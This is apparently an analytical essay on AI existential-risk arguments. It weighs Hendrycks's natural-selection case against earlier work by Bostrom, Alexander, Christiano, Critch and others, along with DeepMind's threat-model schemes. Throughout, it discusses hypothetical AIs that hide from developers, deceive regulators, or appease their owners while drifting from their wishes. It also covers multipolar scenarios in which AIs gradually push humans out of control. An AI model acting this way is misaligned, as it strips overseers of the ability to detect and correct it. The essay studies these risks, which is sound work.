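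Hendrycks's comparison with aviation has the same problem. The Federal Aviation Administration approves new aircraft before they enter service, and he reports that deaths in American commercial aviation fell by 95 percent over 20 years. But he admits that regulators wrote many of the rules after fatal crashes. He wants AI rules to come before the accidents, so regulators would lack much of the experience that made flying safe.

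Governments could agree on a treaty that satisfied one side but not the other. If a treaty required every company to use the same safeguards, no company would lose customers by being careful, and Hendrycks's main worry would be much smaller. Yudkowsky and Soares would still object if the treaty allowed companies to build superintelligence with methods like today's. A treaty that banned superintelligence would meet their demand, but weaker AIs would still compete. Companies could copy the agents that deceive regulators most profitably, and people could come to depend on those agents.

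The ban is harder to achieve, because it would require companies and states to give up what could be the most valuable technology ever built. Shared safety standards would require less of them and have precedents in other industries. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, though, such standards would make the race more orderly but do little to prevent the disaster they predict.

### A careful monopoly

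Hendrycks imagines a monopoly in a short story that he presents as too optimistic. A well-funded laboratory called OpenMind discovers a simple algorithm that can learn any task at least as well as a person. Its researchers have already worked out how to make their AIs always improve human well-being. OpenMind sells the algorithm to companies and governments at a reasonable price, so others have little reason to develop their own. The researchers remain trustworthy despite their power, and their intentions shape nearly all human-level AIs.

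Without rival laboratories, selection has little to act on, although customers might still adapt their copies in different ways and imitate whichever version earned the most. OpenMind could prevent this by controlling what customers can change, and the selection argument would then give almost no reason to worry.

The monopoly does not affect the argument from misaligned optimization. Hendrycks's story turns out well because he assumes that the researchers know how to make an AI beneficial. Equally honest researchers with no rivals could still use training methods that give the AI a goal slightly different from the one they intended. If the AI became capable enough to act on that goal against their wishes, Yudkowsky and Soares would expect everyone to die.

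A monopoly would help mainly by giving the researchers time. They could wait ten years without losing customers and spend those years trying to understand what training produces. If they used the time only to run more tests on weak systems, they would still rely on methods that nobody had tried on a strong one.

Hendrycks's other doubts about such a monopoly do not depend on selection either. A small group that controls advanced AI could use it to serve itself, or make its own moral mistakes permanent. He points out that an AI built in the 1960s would have absorbed the racism and sexism of the time, and that people today probably have serious moral faults they do not notice. Ending competition would not reduce these risks and might make them worse.

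### Ten developers, nine of whom have solved alignment

In a less extreme world, ten developers each have a tenth of the market. Nine can make AIs that reliably do what their developers intend, and the tenth cannot or does not try. The danger from misaligned optimization depends on how powerful the tenth developer's AI becomes. If it is the first superintelligence, or can quickly make itself far stronger than the others, the other nine AIs may not save anyone, even though they do what their developers intend.

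If the AIs remain roughly equal in power, the nine developers and their AIs could restrain the tenth by forming the coalition Hendrycks proposes, which he calls a Leviathan. He says this works only while no single agent is stronger than all the others combined, and he notes that wealth and power often end up highly concentrated. The coalition would start in a strong position because it would have nine-tenths of the market.

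Selection could weaken that position without any sudden jump in ability. Suppose the careless developer's agents have fewer restrictions, so their use grows 10 percent faster each quarter than that of the other agents. They will make up half the market after about 23 quarters, or nearly six years. At that point the coalition no longer has a clear majority, though no AI has escaped or attacked anyone. The older argument would not lead us to expect this, because no AI's goals have changed.

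The result depends entirely on the careless developer's advantage. If aligned agents are just as cheap and useful as the others, or if fines and lost customers cancel the 10 percent advantage, the careless developer stays at a tenth of the market. Ordinary regulation could then be enough to stop selection from making things worse, but Yudkowsky and Soares would still want to prevent that developer from building a superintelligence.

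The other nine might also respond to their losses by loosening the rules on their own agents. They could do this even if they still knew how to align an AI, because an aligned AI does what its developer intends, and a developer that is losing customers may intend something riskier. Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, has argued that obedient AIs would not be enough to keep people safe.

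## Whether competition among many AIs is a separate danger

Critch made that argument in 2021, two years before Hendrycks's paper, and others had made versions of it earlier. Longtime safety writers had worried since at least 2004 that competition could ruin the future even if no single AI turned against its makers. Some based this worry on natural selection, while others assumed only that rivals react to each other. Judging how much Hendrycks added requires distinguishing these two ideas.

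### Bostrom's two dystopias

Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, asks whether evolution will go on producing things that people value. He lists a self-improving AI with badly chosen goals among the sudden disasters that could end the human world, then sets those aside to look at slow ones, so he was already treating evolution as a separate danger from such an AI.

His main scenario is about uploads, which are human minds copied into software. Uploads that want to compete start buying skills they used to have themselves. They rent arithmetic from one supplier and language from another, and eventually hire a module to make decisions about their own lives. Some prefer to do things for themselves, but they are less efficient and are outcompeted. The result could be a rich, technologically advanced society in which nobody is conscious, so nobody benefits from the wealth. In a second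 scenario, the workers are still conscious but do nothing except dull work, because love, jokes and games no longer help anyone to spread.

Bostrom takes these outcomes seriously because people today are far from maximizing their number of offspring. A man who wanted to do that would donate as much sperm as he could. Humans reproduce too slowly for selection to have adapted them to modern life, but an upload could copy itself almost instantly, and a population of uploads might double within days.

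Bostrom considers two remedies. One is to prevent the dangerous variants from arising. Error checking could eliminate nearly all copying mistakes, but minds that learn and combine would still change unpredictably, and some people alive today would happily give up leisure to make more copies of themselves. The other is to change which traits are fit, for example by taxing outsourcing and subsidizing minds that still enjoy life. But a single country that did this would grow more slowly than its rivals, and selection would then act on countries instead. He concludes that only a singleton could control evolution. It could be a dictatorship, a democratic world government, or even a moral code that people everywhere enforced.

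Hendrycks similarly recommends that companies and states cooperate closely enough to remove competitive pressure. Bostrom is less sure, however, that evolution will favor the bad variants. He sees no strong reason to believe or disbelieve it, and mostly assumes it in order to work out what would follow.

He also says that powers that expect to lose might cut back on their pleasant activities before any rival overtakes them, in which case the harm would occur before selection had time to act.

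### Rivals who change their own behavior

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander gives a simple example of such damage in his essay *Meditations on Moloch* (2014). A thousand fish farms share a lake. Each would earn $1,000 a month in clean water, but each farm's waste costs every farm $1 a month, so together they earn nothing. A filter costs $300 a month, and if every farm runs one, each earns $700. But an owner who switches off the filter earns $999, while the others earn $699. Every owner has the same incentive to switch off the filter, and if they all do, they earn nothing again.

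Alexander calls situations like this multipolar traps and names the force behind them Moloch, after a figure in a poem by Allen Ginsberg. He also tells a story about rats on a crowded island, where those that spend time on art are replaced by those that only survive and breed. The rats are an example of selection, but the fish farms are not, because the owners change what they do without any farm expanding, failing or founding another.

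Competition here means that rivals want things they cannot all have and adjust their behavior to each other. Selection means that a population changes because some variants spread more than others. The two often occur together, but either can occur alone. For example, if two civilizations expanded into empty space at different speeds, the slower one would make up a shrinking share of the total even though nobody had taken anything from it. Bostrom counts this as one of two ways to be outcompeted.

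When an owner switches off a filter, the change belongs to the second term of the Price equation, because the farm has changed without leaving more copies. Developers' corrections belong to the same term. In the earlier examples, those corrections held harmful traits back, but under competitive pressure, changes of this kind can promote those traits.

In an invented market of 100 equally large AI companies, 10 are careless. If 40 of the careful ones loosen their rules because they fear losing customers, the careless share jumps from 10 to 50 percent at once. Selection alone would take about 23 quarters to produce the same change, given the 10 percent advantage in the earlier example of a careless developer. If a treaty then removed that advantage, the 40 companies that had loosened their rules reluctantly could tighten them again, but companies that had grown to half the market through carelessness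 would still be there and might not want to change.

Hendrycks blurs this distinction because he counts imitation as part of fitness. If a company copies a rival's less restricted agent, that agent has spread by his definition. This definition is reasonable, but it does not cover a company that loosens its own agent's rules because it expects its rivals to loosen theirs.

### Greedy patterns in training and in the economy

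Christiano describes a different kind of selection in the second of two scenarios in the 2019 post *What failure looks like*. Training tries out many behaviors and keeps those that score well. Some systems that seek influence will score well, because a high score helps them get deployed. Christiano compares this to how competitive economies and ecosystems produce patterns that try to expand. Developers who try to remove such systems may be left with the ones that hide best. Once society relies on many of them, a war or other shock could cause several to stop cooperating at once, and their failures could set off others.

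The selection described in the second part of Christiano's post happens during training, as in the later behavioral selection model, and does not require rival developers. It produces systems with goals their developers did not intend. This part of the post is therefore a version of the argument from misaligned optimization, although it involves many AIs and uses the language of evolution.

Kaj Sotala, a writer on AI risk, came much closer to Hendrycks's conclusion more than ten years before him, in *Technology will destroy human nature* (2012). He refers to Spiegelman's monsters, strands of viral RNA that biologists copied repeatedly in a laboratory. The strands lost most of their genes because shorter ones copied faster. Sotala suggests, only as a possibility, that AGIs without the burden of respecting human life and property may similarly beat those that want to protect humanity, and then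 recycle human settlements into raw materials.

On 31 March 2021, Critch, a former research fellow at Yudkowsky's institute, published the fullest version of the argument before Hendrycks's. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, he tells a story about a "Production Web". Companies buy software that automates management, and those that refuse fall behind. The most automated companies in mining, construction and manufacturing begin to trade mainly with each other. They replace their human workers, who get generous retirement packages, and sell everyone else goods at very low prices. Regulators can no longer follow what the companies are doing, and even board members cannot tell whether the companies are "serving or merely appeasing humanity". By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, people depend on the companies too much to stop them,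 and farmland, drinking water and eventually oxygen run out.

Critch then changes the details of the story, but it ends the same way each time. In one version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, banks automate themselves to keep up, and countries with strict rules relax them because countries with loose rules are booming. He calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that tends to reach the same result whichever agents carry out the steps. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler rejoins them, so it can be easier to redirect the whole group than to keep one member away.

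This suggests that making one AI safer, or shutting down one company, may not change the outcome. Critch recommends both giving AIs strong preferences against human extinction and reducing the pressure to produce. He mentions selection by name only in passing, when he says competition would select for agents that produce things faster. Competition alone explains most of his story, because each company automates in response to the others. Selection also plays some part, since companies that refuse to automate lose out.

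Critch credits Alexander among his predecessors but wrongly says that *Meditations on Moloch* does not directly mention AI. In the essay, Alexander discusses Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and hopes that a superintelligent AI with human values could permanently end the competitive traps he describes.

### Whether it is enough for AIs to obey their owners

Christiano read the Production Web story as an ordinary alignment failure. In the comments, he asked Critch why the companies' shareholders end up with nothing if the AIs are trying to benefit them. He argued that a company run by a loyal AI would also automate, trade and produce efficiently, but would eventually give its owners what they wanted. If food and oxygen were running out, the AI would work as hard to secure them as it did to secure electricity for its factories, or would at least explain to the board what was happening.

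Critch answered that the board might have told the automated chief executive not to. In his scenario, the two at first meet regularly to check that the AI is doing what the board wants. The meetings slow the company down, so the board holds fewer of them, even though the AI warns that its decisions will drift from the board's wishes. Every board would like the others to stop cutting back on meetings, but they fail to agree.

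Christiano considers this AI clearly misaligned because it keeps its owners content from day to day while moving further from what they want. He sees that as a central example of what alignment research tries to prevent. Critch replied that he thinks of alignment as a matter of degree. He warned against treating a number very close to 1 as if it were 1, because 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero. They were partly disagreeing about the word "aligned", which Critch, unlike Christiano, was willing to use for a system that did what its owner asked under the circumstances.

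They also disagreed about how much of a competitive disadvantage it is to care about people. Critch worried that entities that only sought more resources would outcompete those with other goals. Christiano thought they would win extremely slowly. If an economy saves 99 percent of its income on average and one person saves only 95 percent, he said, that person's share of the economy will have fallen by about half by the time the economy has grown 10,000-fold. If wealth grows at a rate proportional to the share of income saved, the fall is only about 31 percent, which strengthens his point. He cited Shulman's argument that altruists can compete, and thought that people could pay for human safety and a good quality of life without falling far behind.

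Critch then described two cultures, A and B, that both want to preserve human values. A subculture devoted to efficiency develops inside A and makes A more productive, so B copies it to keep up. Because the two subcultures share a simple goal, they cooperate better with each other than A and B do, and they eventually displace both. Christiano asked for an example of how this cooperation would work. He argued that if American and Chinese makers of some product shared their methods freely, they would do worse than firms that charged for them, and selection would remove them. Christiano was thus using selection to argue against Critch, because it favors companies that look after themselves over companies that sacrifice profits for the good of a web of companies.

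Shulman, who joined the discussion, doubted that governments would let things go so far. He argued that governments with honest AI advisers would learn they were heading for extinction, and that a handful of powerful states could bargain and force companies to slow down. He thought this was more like avoiding nuclear war than agreeing on climate policy, which is much harder. He conceded that the United States and China might still wreck the world by knowingly taking huge risks, but thought they probably wouldn't.

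Rohin Shah, who summarized the story for his alignment newsletter, found it fairly plausible. He thought it required both poor coordination and poor alignment, and that fixing either would make it much less likely. He tentatively thought technical researchers would do more good by working on alignment, but that a researcher's own interests mattered more.

Christiano is more convincing than Critch about the Production Web as written, because it is hard to see why loyal AIs would let their own shareholders suffocate. But a failure of this kind is still possible with perfectly obedient AIs. Each fish farmer could have an honest AI adviser, and each adviser would correctly report that switching off the filter earns another $299 a month. The advisers could help draft an agreement and watch for cheating, but they would also help any farmer who wanted to cheat. Shulman's optimism is more convincing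 for a few governments than for 1,000 fish farms, because a few governments can watch each other and each has a lot to lose. AI companies are somewhere in between, and the short pauses of 2026 only partly support his optimism.

Obedient AIs could also harm people who do not own any. Critch quotes Katja Grace's example, in which a man called Bob gets a successful business and, in exchange, the AI he uses gets resources in the distant future that Bob does not care about. Bob is satisfied, but everyone else is worse off. Christiano mostly asked how shareholders could lose, so someone with no shares might find his answer less comforting.

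Readers of Critch's post were similarly divided. One reader, who mentored newcomers to alignment, had them all study it because it shows that disaster does not require one agent to take over the world. Another thought it was well written but a distraction, because in their view the biggest dangers come from agents.

### Critch's odds

Two years later, Critch estimated the probability of doom at about 80 percent, according to the same weekly survey in which Mowshowitz discussed Hanson. The estimate included about 20 percent from a single AI like the one Yudkowsky fears, and about 50 percent from interactions among many AIs some years after developers have built AIs that obey their creators.

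This fairly summarizes what Critch wrote in *My May 2023 priorities for AI x-safety* (2023), with two small differences. Critch gives a range of 15 to 25 percent for extinction caused by a single out-of-control AI. He also gives humanity about a 20 percent chance of surviving the next 50 years, so the 80 percent covers extinction from any cause, although he expects AI to be crucial. If the two kinds of AI disaster do not overlap, they account for 65 to 75 of the 80 percentage points.

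Critch thinks the chance of survival is below 10 percent without a major international effort to regulate how people use AI. He calls the probability of an adequate effort small. But his overall estimate of a 20 percent chance of survival implies that the probability of an adequate effort is at least 11 percent, even if such an effort would guarantee survival.

Critch's estimates changed a lot between 2021 and 2023. In the 2021 discussion with Shulman, he saw at least a 10 percent chance this century that rival cultures would give up control of their technology until humanity died out, and no more than about a 3 percent chance that a single power would take over. By 2023 he had raised his estimate for a single AI from 10–15 percent to 15–25 percent because he considered Microsoft's recent behavior reckless. None of these figures comes from a model, and the two sets cover slightly different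 events, so the exact numbers deserve little weight. Both times, though, Critch considered interactions among many AIs the larger danger.

Mowshowitz agreed with Critch that obedience would probably not save us in a world with many AGIs, but thought Critch was very optimistic about getting obedient AIs at all. He was puzzled that Critch opposed pivotal acts, in which the first developer of a powerful AI uses it to stop others from building dangerous ones. If a world with many AGIs is likely to kill everyone, Mowshowitz could not see what else offered hope. Critch answers that people with a lot of power who pursue grand strategies usually make extinction more likely. Bostrom's essay faces the same difficulty. He thinks only a singleton can control evolution, but trying to create one might start the conflict it was meant to prevent.

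### Classifying the argument

In November 2022, members of DeepMind's safety team, including Zachary Kenton, reviewed existing threat models, which are accounts of how a harm comes about that are specific enough to suggest what would prevent it. Their summary, *Clarifying AI X-risk*, sorts the threat models by the technical source of misalignment and by the path to disaster. The source can be specification gaming, in which a system exploits flaws in the goal its developers specified, or goal misgeneralization, in which it learns a goal that fits its training but produces unwanted behavior in other situations. The path is either a misaligned system's pursuit of power or the interaction of multiple systems.

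Most of the agreement was about power-seeking. Five threat models, including one by Christiano, combined power-seeking with both sources of misalignment, as did the account that the DeepMind group itself agreed on. The other path has a separate row in the table, partly filled with question marks.

Hendrycks's paper came out a few months later and does not fit neatly into this scheme. His stories about companies that loosen their rules belong under the interaction of multiple systems, and his passages about agents that preserve themselves to achieve their goals belong under the pursuit of power. Neither technical source describes his argument well. An agent that breaks into a competitor's systems because its owner wants results may have learned exactly what its developer intended, in which case there is no technical misalignment to classify. One could still call the problem specification gaming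 by the whole market, which rewards profit when people want something broader.

The group's companion post, *Threat Model Literature Review*, explains that the group judged each threat model by how well it helped to choose alignment research projects. A threat model that mainly calls for treaties and regulators would score badly on that test even if it were correct, so absence from the center of such a table is only weak evidence that a danger isn't real. *Cheat sheet of AI X-risk* criticizes the scheme on other grounds, calling it inadequate because it treats the technical causes in some of the threat models too crudely.

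A more recent scheme from the company accommodates Hendrycks's argument better. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind divide the severe risks of AGI into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. Structural risks arise from interactions among many people, organizations and AIs, where correcting any one of them would not have prevented the harm. This matches how Hendrycks and his coauthors classified evolutionary pressures in 2023, as an environmental or structural cause, separate from rogue AIs. The DeepMind researchers thus recognize a separate kind of danger that includes the one Hendrycks describes, but they focus on technical approaches to misuse and misalignment and leave most of the work on structural risks to others.

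### Losing influence without losing a fight

Jan Kulveit, David Duvenaud and four coauthors developed the idea without relying on a population of selfish AIs in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AIs can fill these roles more cheaply, institutions will have less reason to consider what people want. A government funded by taxes on AI companies might come to resemble one that is funded by oil and can ignore its citizens. The systems also affect each other, since companies that no longer need workers can use their wealth to influence laws, and people with less economic power will find it harder to resist.

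This argument rests mostly on competition. A company replaces its staff because its rivals are doing so, and a state that refuses to automate becomes weaker than its neighbors. Selection matters mainly in culture, where ideas that suit AIs could spread once AIs produce and pass on much of the content. Even there, the danger does not require AIs that want to spread. A ministry staffed by fully obedient AIs could neglect citizens because it no longer depended on them.

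Mowshowitz endorsed the main point. He described gradual disempowerment as the default outcome if nothing more dramatic goes wrong first. Even if developers learn to align an AI with its user, he argued, people will keep handing over power to stay competitive. This is a stronger endorsement than Critch got from Christiano or Shulman, but their objection applies here too, that loyal AIs can warn citizens and officials early and help them organize.

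Kulveit replied to this kind of objection in a later post, comparing some discussions of the problem to a shell game. People say the government will keep the economy serving humans, and when asked about the government, they say aligned AIs will take care of it. The complaint is fair if nobody says whom those AIs obey, but it is less fair to Shulman, who explained which governments would act and why they would want to. The remaining question is whether they would act while people still had enough influence to make them do so.

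In a 2025 talk, *Can goodness compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asked whether good values can compete in the long run with systems that pursue only growth. Like Shulman, he compared such systems to locusts. The question remains even if developers have solved alignment, because someone might deliberately build such a system. It also depends more on selection than *Gradual Disempowerment* does, since it concerns what kinds of beings will make up most of the future. Shulman's reply, that good people can grow fast first and enjoy life later, works only if those people can tell when the competition is over. Preventing these systems from competing would take something like Bostrom's singleton, which could fall into the wrong hands.

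### What Hendrycks added

Others argued before Hendrycks that competition among many AIs could push humans aside, and that only coordination could prevent it. Bostrom argued in 2004 that a country acting alone could not solve the problem, and explained why more clearly than Hendrycks does. Two years before Hendrycks's story about an executive and an AI assistant, Critch described companies that automate step by step until nobody is in control.

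Hendrycks fills a gap in Bostrom's argument, which assumes that the joyless variants are fitter. Hendrycks tries to show which traits selection would favor in AIs that companies build and sell, without relying on uploads or distant technology. He states the conditions under which selection occurs and argues that today's AI development meets them. He also examines reciprocity, kin selection and group selection to explain why cooperation might leave humans out. EJT found weaknesses in that part of the paper, but he could do so only because Hendrycks had spelled out what earlier writers took for granted.

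Hendrycks also extends Christiano's warning that removing influence-seeking systems during training could leave those that hide best. He applies similar reasoning to products already in use, where people stop using the AIs they catch misbehaving and keep the rest. Competition alone does not predict this outcome, because it can happen without any company wanting a deceptive agent or knowing that it has one.

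But Hendrycks often uses selection to explain things that competition explains just as well. The executive in his TIME essay gives the assistant more power because rival firms are doing the same. This could happen even if every firm used identical software and none of them grew or failed. Boudry and Friederich's comparison with dog breeding does not rebut that story, because the executive fully controls which AI the firm uses and still ends up with little control over the firm. Hendrycks presented the story as evolution, which exposed it to objections that do not apply to Critch's version or to *Gradual Disempowerment*.

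Selection affects what happens after an agreement to end the race. If it had already filled the market with agents that are hard to remove and good at avoiding detection, those agents would remain, and somebody would still have to find them.
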